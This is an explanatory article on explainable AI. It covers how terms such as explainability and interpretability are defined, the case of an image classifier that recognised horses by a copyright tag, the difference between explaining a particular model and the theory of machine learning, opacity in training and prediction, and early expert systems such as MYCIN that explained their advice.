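# Explainable AI: what the field explains, for whom, and how it differs from the theory of machine learning

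## What is explainable AI?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field aimed at making the behaviour of particular AI systems understandable to people. A loan applicant may want to know why a bank's scoring system turned the application down. An engineer at the bank may want to know what the same system relies on across all applications. Researchers devise methods for answering such questions, then check whether the answers are true of the system and whether they help the person who asked. *Explainable AI*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, dates the field's present shape to after 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme of that name. The underlying problem is that nobody writes down the rules by which most of today's AI systems decide.

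### From training data to a system in use

In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule. In machine learning, people choose only the general form of the rules, called the architecture, and a computer fits the details to examples, called the training data. The training data might be photographs labeled with what they show. The architecture is a fixed arrangement of calculations that every input passes through. Most current AI uses neural networks, in which the calculations are arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as one that turns negative sums into zero) and passes the result on. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the model's parameters.

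The loss function measures the gap between the model's outputs and the correct labels as a single number, which is higher when the model does worse. The learning process adjusts the parameters to lower that number. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the average loss on the training data, the usual step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η scales the step. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times.

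Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe one such training run in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They took a neural network that already sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and trained it further on PASCAL VOC, a public collection that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. They gave the network 20 outputs, one for each kind of object in the collection, from aeroplanes to sofas. They cropped and mirrored each photograph to make ten samples, which gave 115,300 training samples in total. Their loss function was a hinge loss, which penalises any score that does not fall clearly on the right side of the line between "present" and "absent". Training ran for 15,000 steps, each on 256 samples, at a learning rate of 0.001.

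The learning process produces a trained model, here a fixed function that takes a photograph and returns 20 scores. Its makers usually judge it on test data, examples that the learning process never used. A deployed system includes more than the model. A bank's credit system, for example, may include a model that estimates the chance of default, the cut-off above which the bank refuses a loan, the software that fills in the model's inputs, and perhaps a clerk who can overrule the result. If the bank refuses a loan today because it lowered the cut-off last week, an explanation of the model alone will miss the reason.

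### Why a readable network can still be a black box

Researchers call a trained network a black box even though anyone who has its file can print every parameter and follow the arithmetic from a given photograph to its score. The term covers two situations, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguish in a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). They call a system a "closed box" if people can obtain only its outputs, as with a commercial model that customers reach over the internet. They call it an "opaque box" if it lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that people cannot understand its decision process from its structure. Giving people access to a closed box's parameters means it is no longer closed, but it may still be opaque, and ISO/IEC add that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible in this sense.

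The difficulty comes partly from a model's size and partly from its form. IEEE describes it as the lack of any readable correspondence between a parameter and a concept. For example, no single weight in an image classifier stands for "mane". A linear model multiplies each input by one weight and adds the results, so anyone who reads the weights knows how much each input counts in every case. In a nonlinear model, what counts can change from case to case, so a person can't learn what counts in each case from a single reading of the parameters. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of ships, where a network's score depended on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others.

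### The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

The same researchers compared their network with an older kind of image classifier, the Fisher vector classifier, which condenses small patches of a picture into one long list of statistics and then applies a linear rule to the list. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Average precision measures how reliably a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The researchers then computed heatmaps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the score. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner.

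About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carried such a tag, which was distinctive of horse photographs. A heatmap can only suggest what a classifier relies on, and editing the pictures gave stronger evidence. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector classifier from detecting a horse but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow made the Fisher vector classifier detect a horse.

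The test score could not have revealed this, because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the tags in about the same proportion. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recount that the organisers had gathered the photographs automatically from the website Flickr, and that neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years, presumably because nobody had searched the thousands of images for them. Samek and Müller call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. The horse got about nine in ten answers right by reading the questioner's reactions.

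The Fisher vector classifier had this problem with boats too. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had earlier used the same two models to ask whether a good test score shows that a model has learned sensible features. The Fisher vector classifier scored less than seven percentage points below the network on boats, but it recognized them mostly by the water below them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues later gave it a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it classified the picture as "aeroplane".

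The network also relied on an artefact in its training pictures. The researchers had made the pictures square by repeating the pixels at the border, which in aeroplane pictures often produced bands of plain blue, and the network partly relied on these bands to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only when they had a computer sort the heatmaps into groups. The copyright tag was easier to spot because it sat in one corner and anyone who saw the heatmap could identify it.

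### Explainability, interpretability, transparency

The field's main terms have no settled usage. Several organizations have tried to distinguish explainability from interpretability, including ISO/IEC (2020) in a report on testing AI-based systems and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) in a draft taxonomy of AI risk, but their definitions differ.

| Text | Explainability | Interpretability |
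|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 2020 | "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result" | "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works" |
| NIST, 2021 draft | "whether model operations can be easily understood" | whether systems "provide output that can be used to make a meaningful decision" |
| IEEE, undated | "being able to say why a particular output was produced" | "being able to inspect the model's mechanism directly" |
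| ISO/IEC, 2025 | "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" | not separated from explainability |

In a 2020 report, ISO/IEC used explainability to refer to a single result and interpretability to refer to the workings behind it. The NIST draft uses the terms in nearly the opposite way. ISO/IEC dropped the distinction in its 2025 specification. There it points to "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, uses explainability as the umbrella term, and notes that some circles call the same concept interpretability. Different committees wrote the two ISO/IEC documents, one for software engineering and one for AI. The 2025 specification did not formally replace the 2020 report, which ISO/IEC still listed as published in June 2026.

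Academic authors are no more consistent. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes a common distinction in which explainability means giving people an accessible explanation of an output, and interpretability means how far experts can understand a model's internal workings. The paper then drops the distinction because much of the literature uses the words interchangeably. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, also finds that the field lacks a unified working definition. A reader loses little by taking interpretability to mean how far a person can understand a model, and by checking which meaning an author gives each word when the two are distinguished.

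Transparency is easier to distinguish from explainability. ISO/IEC call a system transparent when "appropriate information" about it, such as its limitations, design choices and data sources, reaches the people concerned. A bank could publish all of this about its lending system, and an applicant might still not know why it refused the loan.

NIST took another approach in 2021 and set out what an explainable system should do. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, name the principles Explanation, Meaningful, Explanation Accuracy and Knowledge Limits:

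- Explanation: the system supplies "accompanying evidence or reason(s)" for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality.
- Meaningful: the explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
- Explanation Accuracy: an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or accurately reflects the system's process.
- Knowledge Limits: the system "only operates under conditions for which it was designed" and when it is confident enough in its output. A classifier of bird species should decline to name a species when a user submits a photograph of an apple.

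Explanation accuracy, which many researchers call faithfulness, is separate from the accuracy of the decision. Suppose someone had added the caption "this picture contains the shape of a horse" to explain the Fisher vector classifier's decisions. On most horse photographs, the decision would have been right and the caption easy to understand, but the caption would have been a false explanation whenever the score came from the copyright tag. Phillips and colleagues also point out that the principles can conflict. A detailed explanation that matches the system's process may be useless to a layperson, and a short, clear one may leave out much of what the system does.

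### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output. For example, the bank's system refused this application because the applicant's debts were high for their stated income. A global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour as a whole. In the bank's system, the ratio of debt to income counts most across all applications, and length of employment counts little.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a decision tree that sorts loan applications with five yes-or-no questions. A post hoc explanation, such as the heatmaps of the horse photographs, comes from a separate method applied after training. A model with a simple form is easy to follow only while it stays small, which is why IEEE lists *shallow* decision trees and regressions with a *modest* number of features among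 the interpretable models.

The two distinctions are independent of each other. Phillips and colleagues observe that reading a whole decision tree gives a global explanation, while tracing a single case through it gives a local one. Researchers can also combine local explanations into a global one. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of horse photographs and found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier: it responded to horse and rider, to hurdles and other riding equipment, to the tag in upright pictures, and to the tag in wide ones.

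Two forms of explanation recur throughout the field. A feature attribution divides an output into amounts credited to each input. The heatmaps are attributions over pixels, and in the method behind them the amounts R₁, …, R_d for the d pixels are meant to add up to the model's score f(x). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had had €3,000 less debt. In a more recent line of research, mechanistic interpretability, researchers look inside a trained network for the parts and steps that produce its behaviour. Dhar and colleagues remark that these researchers and the older XAI community have so far worked mostly separately.

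### Which systems, which outputs, which audiences

Most work in the field concerns machine learning, but Phillips and colleagues intend their principles to apply to every AI technique. The outputs they consider include a loan decision, a list of recommended films, a spam filter's decision and the path of a self-driving car. They accept that some systems need no explanation. Samek and Müller note that little harm results when a phone camera fails to find a face, but one wrong output in medicine or driving can endanger a life.

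Definitions of the field differ in breadth. For Phillips and colleagues, an explanation can cover a system's "process", which includes its documentation and information about the data behind it. ISO/IEC would classify much of this as transparency, which it excludes from explainability, along with AI literacy.

Researchers agree more widely that an explanation needs a specific audience. Dhar and colleagues sort the people involved into developers, operators (such as doctors and bankers), validators (such as auditors), and subjects (the patients and customers whom the decisions affect). A pixel-by-pixel heatmap may be useful to a developer but uninformative to a patient.

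An explanation of how a trained model behaves also doesn't explain why training produced that behavior. The heatmaps and edited pictures show that one classifier's score for "horse" depended on the tag, but not why that model learned to rely on the tag while the other learned to rely on the animal. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the small, uniform training set, to the Fisher vector method's separate encoding of each region of a picture, and to what the network had already learned from a larger and more varied set of photographs. Machine learning theory studies whether explanations of this kind hold for whole classes of models.

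## How does explaining a system differ from explaining why machine learning works?

An engineer may want to know why a classifier labelled one photograph "horse", while a mathematician may want to know why neural networks do well on photographs they weren't trained on. Both would say they are trying to explain machine learning, but they want different things explained and draw on different facts. The philosopher Räz (2024) uses this difference to sort explanations of machine learning in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*.

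### The parts of supervised learning

Räz's scheme covers supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples that come with the correct answers. Räz divides it into five parts:

- S is the system in the world that people want predictions about, such as borrowers and whether they repay.
- D is the dataset drawn from S, a list of inputs x with their correct answers y.
- F is the function from inputs to outputs, which is meant to match the relation between x and y. Its output for one input is the prediction ŷ.
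- M is the model that computes F, including its parameters.
- O is the optimisation procedure that adjusts the parameters, in other words the learning process.

F and M are separate because different models can compute the same function. A bank could store one lending rule as a formula, a decision tree and a printed table. If all three give every applicant the same answer, they are different models that compute the same function.

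Räz writes each explanation's type as an arrow, with what does the explaining on the left and what needs explaining on the right. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels of one photograph that most affect the model's score, much like the heatmaps of the horse photographs. Its type is M → ŷ, because it uses the trained model M to explain one output ŷ. The learning process O appears on neither side, since anyone who has the network's file can compute the map without knowing how the network got its parameters. Räz observes that the usual XAI methods are all of this kind.

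A theory of generalisation belongs elsewhere in the scheme. A model generalises if it does well on inputs outside its training data. Räz assigns the type {M, O} → F to the "information bottleneck" method, in which researchers examine the phases of a network's training to explain how well it generalises. This explanation relies partly on the learning process and does not concern any single output. In a complete theory, M and F would stand for whole classes of networks and functions.

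| Question | Type |
|---|---|
| Why did this photograph get the label "horse"? | M → ŷ |
| How does a model behave, if outsiders can only send it new inputs D′? | {D′, F} → F |
| Why does training produce functions that generalise? | {M, O} → F |
| What can a network teach doctors about a disease? | F, M or O → S |

Räz uses the scheme to correct the common claim that people affected by a decision have no interest in a model's inner workings. Even if a loan applicant doesn't want M or O explained, the best explanation of the refusal may still have to draw on them, and someone who can only query the system from outside cannot give that explanation. Räz also warns against narrowing the question too early. Someone who tells the applicant which changes would have reversed the decision takes F as given, but the applicant may want to dispute F and ask why the bank used this model and not another.

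### A refused loan and a million candidate rules

Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1H + 0.2IH.

I is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 for a clean credit history and 0 otherwise. The last term adds 0.2 only for applicants who have both. The bank approves scores of 0.6 or more. Applicants with neither advantage score 0.2, those with only a clean history 0.3, those with only a high income 0.5, and those with both 0.8.

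An applicant with I = 0 and H = 0 asks why the bank refused. Approval requires both a high income and a clean history, and this applicant has neither. A more detailed explanation could divide the score between the two inputs or list the changes that would reverse the decision, but those details follow from the same four scores.

A learning theorist would ask a different question about the same bank. Suppose the bank's computer found the rule by searching a list of one million candidates, fixed in advance, for the one that made the fewest mistakes on 10,000 past cases. With so many candidates, a bad rule might fit those cases by luck. The question is how far a rule's training error (its share of mistakes on the 10,000 cases) can be from its true error (its share of mistakes in the whole population the cases came from).

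The derivation starts with a single rule. If the n past cases are independent draws from the population, the training error is an average of n right-or-wrong results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average strays: the probability that it lies more than ε from the true error is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For N rules, the probability that at least one of them strays that far is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2Ne^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

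ε = √( ln(2N/0.05) / 2n ).

With N = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, this is √(ln(40,000,000)/20,000), or about 0.03. So with 95% probability, every one of the million rules has a training error within about 3 percentage points of its true error, including the rule the computer picked. If that rule got 8% of the past cases wrong, the bank can expect it to get between 5% and 11% of new ones wrong. For a single rule chosen beforehand, the margin would be 1.4 points. Searching a million rules only about doubles the margin, because the formula uses the logarithm of N.

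This result doesn't help the applicant understand the refusal, because its derivation doesn't involve income or credit history. The margin would be the same for a rule that refused people because of their postcode. The explanation of the refusal, in turn, doesn't show how often the bank is wrong, since it would be identical if a clerk had made up the formula without looking at any data. The same formula could be wrong about 8% of applicants in a town with steady jobs and 30% in a town whose main employer has just closed.

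The bound requires past cases to come from the same population as future applicants. A recession breaks that condition, and so does the fact that a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to. The explanation of the refusal stays correct in both situations because it describes only what the formula does with two inputs.

In Räz's terms, the explanation of the refusal has the type M → ŷ, like the saliency map. The bound explains why errors on D are a good guide to errors in S, using the number of candidate functions and the way D was drawn from S. It holds whatever method the computer used to search the list of candidates, so it doesn't explain the learning process either.

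### Explanations for whole classes of models

The same formula does not give a useful bound for neural networks. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. If each setting counts as a candidate rule, 10,000 training cases give a margin of about 3,300 percentage points. The bound still holds, but it excludes no possible error rate, since none can exceed 100%. Yet networks with many more parameters than training examples often generalise well.

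Räz treats this as the leading case of "theoretical explanation." The puzzle concerns a regularity across many networks, tasks and kinds of data, rather than a particular photograph or dataset. Räz expects the answer to also be statistical, perhaps with an account of the kinds of data on which networks succeed. As of 2024, Räz found promising proposals but no satisfactory answer.

*The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (Räz and Beisbart, 2022) describes an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and others randomly shuffled the labels of standard image collections and trained networks on the result. The networks still learned to give the training images their shuffled labels, which they could do only by memorising them. They failed on new images because random labels have no pattern to learn. Yet networks that can memorise random labels also learn something general when the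 labels are real. A bound that depends only on how many functions a network could compute, like the one for the bank, is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

Räz's other examples of theoretical explanation concern optimisation and expressivity. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, so it could easily stop in a shallow dip far above the lowest point, but in practice it usually reaches a low loss. Theorists have proved that some simplified networks, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, will not get stuck when trained on certain kinds of data. On expressivity, an early theorem shows that a network with one kind of nonlinear unit can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. But the network in the proof does not come from training, and the early results for shallow networks needed a number of parameters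 that grew exponentially with the size of the input.

Räz calls these "how-possibly" explanations. They show how a network could reach a low loss or represent a complicated function, but not whether the networks used in practice do so for the same reason. Theorists are now working towards more realistic cases, and some of this work belongs to a proposed theory called learning mechanics.

Particular explanations can sometimes be deduced from general ones. Anyone who knows the loan model's four scores, for example, can answer every "what if" question about it. Räz points out that nobody can grasp the whole function a large network computes, so people explain single outputs instead. Explanations of a particular system cannot be deduced in a comparable way from the theory of generalisation. Räz hopes that a better theory would reveal when networks rely on accidental features of their data, as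 the Fisher vector classifier did with the copyright tag, and so help people decide where to use them. Until then, Räz thinks, the levels of explanation remain poorly connected.

### Short code and long networks

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people clearly understand the learning process better than the trained model. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students in an ordinary course learn to follow such code. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can work out from those weights how it tells a cat from a dog.

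For Lillicrap and Kording, understanding a trained network means having a description compact enough that a programmer could use it to write the network without training it. Whether such a description exists depends on how far the network's task can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known short list of this kind, although writers of Go manuals have long tried to distil the game. A few good rules help, but the many rules left out still matter a great deal.

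They expect image recognition to resemble Go, because most of the information in a trained network consists of particular facts about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, which nobody could work out from a general principle. They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As of 2019, researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to interpret than the large ones.

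The argument is persuasive about complete descriptions, but less so about explanations of single outputs, which can leave out nearly everything the model has learned. "It responded to the copyright tag" is short and true for many of the horse photographs, even though the whole classifier is far too big to understand at once. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that someone may find a compact description, or prove that none is possible.

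The other half of their claim, that people understand the training code, needs qualifying. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with it. They call the training procedure transparent and the trained network opaque, and point out that beginners routinely program the procedure. But someone can know every step of a procedure and still have little idea where it will lead. For example, a one-line rule from population biology repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Ten repetitions starting from 0.51 give 0.530, while ten starting from 0.52 give 0.996.

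### Prediction opacity and learning opacity

That example comes from Stein and Raidl's *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), which distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about neural networks. Prediction opacity means not knowing why a trained model gives the outputs it does. Learning opacity means not understanding how the weights change during training, and why training is fast or slow, succeeds or fails, or ends where it does. Learning opacity can't be due to lack of access, because the people who design a network have the code, the data and every setting, and they still face it.

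This is compatible with what Lillicrap and Kording say about code, as long as "understanding the learning process" can mean either knowing the rule by which the weights change or knowing what follows from that rule. People know the rule but often don't know its consequences.

#### Earlier versions of the distinction

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had already separated the learning process from the trained model. It listed three levels at which a model might be transparent. A model is transparent as a whole if a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time, and transparent in its parts if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. The third level, "algorithmic transparency", applies to the learning algorithm. Linear models have it because mathematicians understand the shape of their loss and can prove that training will reach a unique solution.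 Deep learning lacks it because, as Lipton wrote of the procedures that train the networks, "we don't understand how they work".

Algorithmic transparency was the one item on Lipton's list that concerned learning, but some later XAI papers use the term to describe prediction instead. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the steps by which a model generates its output. Its example is a classifier that gives each new case the label of the most similar stored case, which involves hardly any learning process to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also applies the term to the path from input to output, and credits Lipton's framework. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), however, distinguishes the interpretability of the algorithm from that of the trained model.

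Boge (2022), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned. "How-opacity" concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, and Boge thinks it is much like the opacity of any complicated computer simulation. "What-opacity" concerns the content of the result, and Boge sees it as the special difficulty of deep learning. Boge argues that reducing one kind need not reduce the other, but Stein and Raidl think that progress on learning opacity would most likely help with prediction opacity too, because the learning process produces the prediction function.

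*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) gives the best argument that the two kinds of explanation are separate. Søgaard takes small models that everyone finds easy to understand, adds one property at a time, and asks whether an expert could still explain them. One of these models, naive Bayes, classifies by counting how often each feature occurs with each label. With a million parameters, it is too big for anyone to see why it gives a particular output, yet every parameter is still a simple frequency that anyone can recompute from the data. Conversely, a person can easily follow the predictions of a neural network with only two parameters, but the values of those parameters may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived, which nobody normally records.

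The loan formula could be a case like this. It has only four numbers, so its decisions are easy to understand, but the formula doesn't show why training would have produced 0.2 for the last term.

#### Three sources of learning opacity

Stein and Raidl treat training as a complex system, like a climate or a population of predators and prey. They argue that three features of such systems each make the learning process harder to understand.

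Before training starts, the computer draws the weights at random from a probability distribution, a step called initialisation. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which researchers changed only the parameters of that distribution. On one task, a network learned successfully with one setting and failed to learn at all with another. For networks with one common nonlinear function, the difference in test error reached about 12%. Part of the reason is saturation, which occurs when a unit's input is so large that its output almost stops responding, so the weights feeding it hardly change. Stein and Raidl conclude that researchers lack "pragmatic understanding" of training, meaning the ability to steer it and to foresee its general course without running it.

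The studies they cite, by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio and by Kaiming He and colleagues, are partly evidence against their view. Besides reporting the sensitivity, each study used a mathematical argument about how signals grow or shrink from layer to layer to derive a better way of setting the initial weights, and both methods became standard. Theory can evidently remove some learning opacity, at least where the cause is as simple as this.

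The gradient that changes each weight depends on all the current weights, so every change to a weight alters the gradient for the next change. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback loop may be why theorists have no manageable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers run experiments instead, which have the usual problems of experimental science. Stein and Raidl mention vague concepts, statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold, studies designed to favour the result the researchers hoped for, and findings that other teams cannot reproduce.

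Feedback and nonlinearity together make training hard to understand. A linear model fitted by gradient descent on squared error also has feedback, because each weight's change depends on all the others. But every step over the full dataset multiplies the remaining distance to the best weights by the same fixed matrix, so anyone can calculate the weights after any number of steps. In a nonlinear network, the multiplier changes as the weights change. This fits Lipton's remark that linear models are the ones whose training people understand.

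**Training data.** Changing the training data changes what a network learns, sometimes in ways that are hard to foresee. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. How well it did on new shapes depended on whether it was trained first on easier shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles), and on when the researchers switched to the harder ones. In another, altering a single training image too slightly for a person to see reversed the trained model's predictions for 16 out of 30 test images.

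Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without these features would no longer be the same kind of learning. That seems right for predicting each training run in detail. It is less clear for broad regularities. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather a year ahead, but they know that January will be colder than July in Berlin. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of coarse description. They also leave open whether an explanation of a training phenomenon would carry over from one dataset to another, because they know of no study that has tested this.

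### Where explainable AI stops

Stein and Raidl connect XAI only with prediction opacity. They say the field arose from the need to overcome it, and they treat learning opacity as a separate, neglected subject. Räz does not separate the subjects this way, and treats XAI as part of interpretability, which Räz defines as the problem of understanding properties of models or classes of models. Under this definition, a theorem about which functions a network can represent contributes to interpretability, even though the people who prove such theorems do not usually describe their work that way.

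This is partly a choice of labels, and Stein and Raidl's usage is closer to what most XAI researchers do. But an XAI explanation can still refer to the learning process. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues explained one system's behaviour by its data when they traced the classifier's reliance on the copyright tag partly to its training set.

Some methods explain an output by tracing it back to the training examples that most influenced it. Søgaard compares them to a doctor who justifies a diagnosis by citing earlier patients with the same symptoms, and warns that these methods are generally unreliable. If two networks start from different random weights and train on the same data in the same order, the methods will identify different examples as influential for each network.

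It works better to separate XAI from machine learning theory by what someone wants explained. XAI concerns the behaviour of particular systems, and any fact may help to explain it, including facts about training. Machine learning theory concerns what holds across a class of models or learning methods. On this reading, explaining why one bank's model gives so much weight to credit history is part of XAI, even if the answer lies in the bank's old records, while explaining why training finds good solutions at all is part of theory.

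### Learning from a model that nobody understands

Scientists increasingly use neural networks to study diseases, materials and particles. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that not understanding a network need not limit what scientists can learn about the world from it. She says the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

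Sullivan begins with cases in which not knowing how a program works internally does no harm. A climate scientist whose model computes factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) does not need to know which of several methods the program uses. Another case is a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two groups live on a checkerboard and residents move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours belong to their own group. The board ends up segregated. We learn nothing more about real cities from knowing the simulation's programming language, but we did learn more from later evidence, still limited, that such preferences influence where people actually live.

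Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of some 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems. The third classified people as gay or straight from dating-site photographs, scoring 91% for men and 83% for women when given five pictures of each person. Doctors already know a great deal about how melanomas look, so they can learn something from the first network. The link is weaker for Deep Patient, because the model seems partly to track which tests doctors had chosen to order. The face classifier's developers took their result as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs. Sullivan concludes that scientists learn different amounts from these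 networks because of the link, since all three are about equally opaque.

In their reply, Räz and Beisbart accept that the link matters but deny that this makes opacity harmless. The comparison can't show that opacity is harmless, because all three cases are equally opaque. Finding out whether opacity matters would require comparing cases that differ in opacity.

They also reject the analogy with factorials. The climate scientist knows exactly what the factorial function is, and lacks only the details of how the program computes it. Nobody has a comparable definition of the function that assigns the right digit to every image of a handwritten number. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are about 10^236 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them.

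The disagreement depends on what "understanding" means. If a network only has to predict well or suggest ideas for further research, Räz and Beisbart agree with Sullivan, though they find the claim weak. If understanding means knowing why something happens in the world, they think a scientist must have grounds for believing that the network succeeds for the right reasons. Nobody knows in general why networks generalise, so a given network may be relying on an accident of the data. Lipton gives the well-known example of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively.

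Räz and Beisbart suggest that theory could help here, through theorems that limit a network's error even in the worst case, but this depends on what the theorem covers. The bank's bound covers only new cases from the same source as the training data. A model that used the asthma pattern would meet this bound as long as hospitals went on treating asthma patients as before. The classifier that relied on the copyright tag would meet it too, just as it passed its real test. Only a theorem that also covered changes in the data could rule such models out.

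Examining that particular classifier exposed the copyright tag. This supports Räz and Beisbart against Sullivan on one point, that researchers often have to find out what a model relies on before they know which link to the world to test. But the problem came from not understanding one trained model, and solving it would not have required a general theory of learning.

The positions have since moved closer. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, also from 2022, Sullivan argues that scientists need more transparency about a model's inferences when mistakes would do more harm. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) holds that a network can give scientists explanatory understanding only if it contains an explanation, and that scientists typically don't know whether it does. Beisbart adds that they may still use the network to gather information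 for their own explanation. Boge thinks Sullivan's account does not go far enough. Unlike the terms of a physical theory, a network's weights have no agreed meaning, so a network could pick out a real pattern that scientists lack the concepts to describe.

Whether a network's opacity matters depends largely on whether people can check its result without relying on the network. Duede (2022) argues that opacity need not matter when a network only points scientists towards a hypothesis, which they then justify by other means. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that people can come to trust a method without understanding how it works, as philosophers have long said of microscopes. In a clear example from mathematics, Duede and Davey imagine an opaque network that produces a proof too long for any human to read, and a simple, well-understood program that checks each step. They argue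 that if the checker accepts the proof, mathematicians know that the theorem is true, even though they don't know how the network found the proof.

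## How did explainable AI become a field of its own?

The first AI programs that could explain their advice were expert systems. People had written every rule by hand, so an explanation only had to show which rules had produced the advice. When programs began to learn from data, they often had no readable rules, so researchers had to construct explanations separately. Most of the field's history follows from that change, although the name "explainable AI" comes from a hand-written program.

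### Tracing hand-written rules

Researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules from experts. One rule states that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule includes a number, 0.8, for how strongly to believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely hold.

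MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity and treated the conditions in those rules as new goals. It pursued each goal by trying further rules or asking the doctor, and recorded every goal, rule and outcome in a history tree.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program moves one step up the tree and prints the rule it is evaluating: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to the family *Enterobacteriaceae*. A second WHY moves up another step and shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. HOW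 moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the program cites rule 27, and when the doctor asks about the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

The program could give these answers in English because its rules were made from 60 building blocks, each with its own translation template. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the condition that had blocked the relevant rules.

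Such explanations are almost automatically faithful because the program prints the rules it has just applied, so nobody had to test whether a printed rule was the real reason for a conclusion. Post hoc explanations of learned models are not guaranteed to be faithful.

### What the rules left out

A faithful trace can still be a poor explanation, as William Clancey found with GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he recalls the surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

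One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. A student who asked why would only see the rule again. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. Neither fact was in the rule, and MYCIN could prescribe correctly without them.

The rules also hid the doctors' strategy. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it asked whether bacteria had caused it, but it could not explain that order, which came from how the rule's author had arranged its conditions. When several rules applied to the same goal, the program tried them in the order in which people had typed them in, so a student could not learn any medical reasoning from that sequence.

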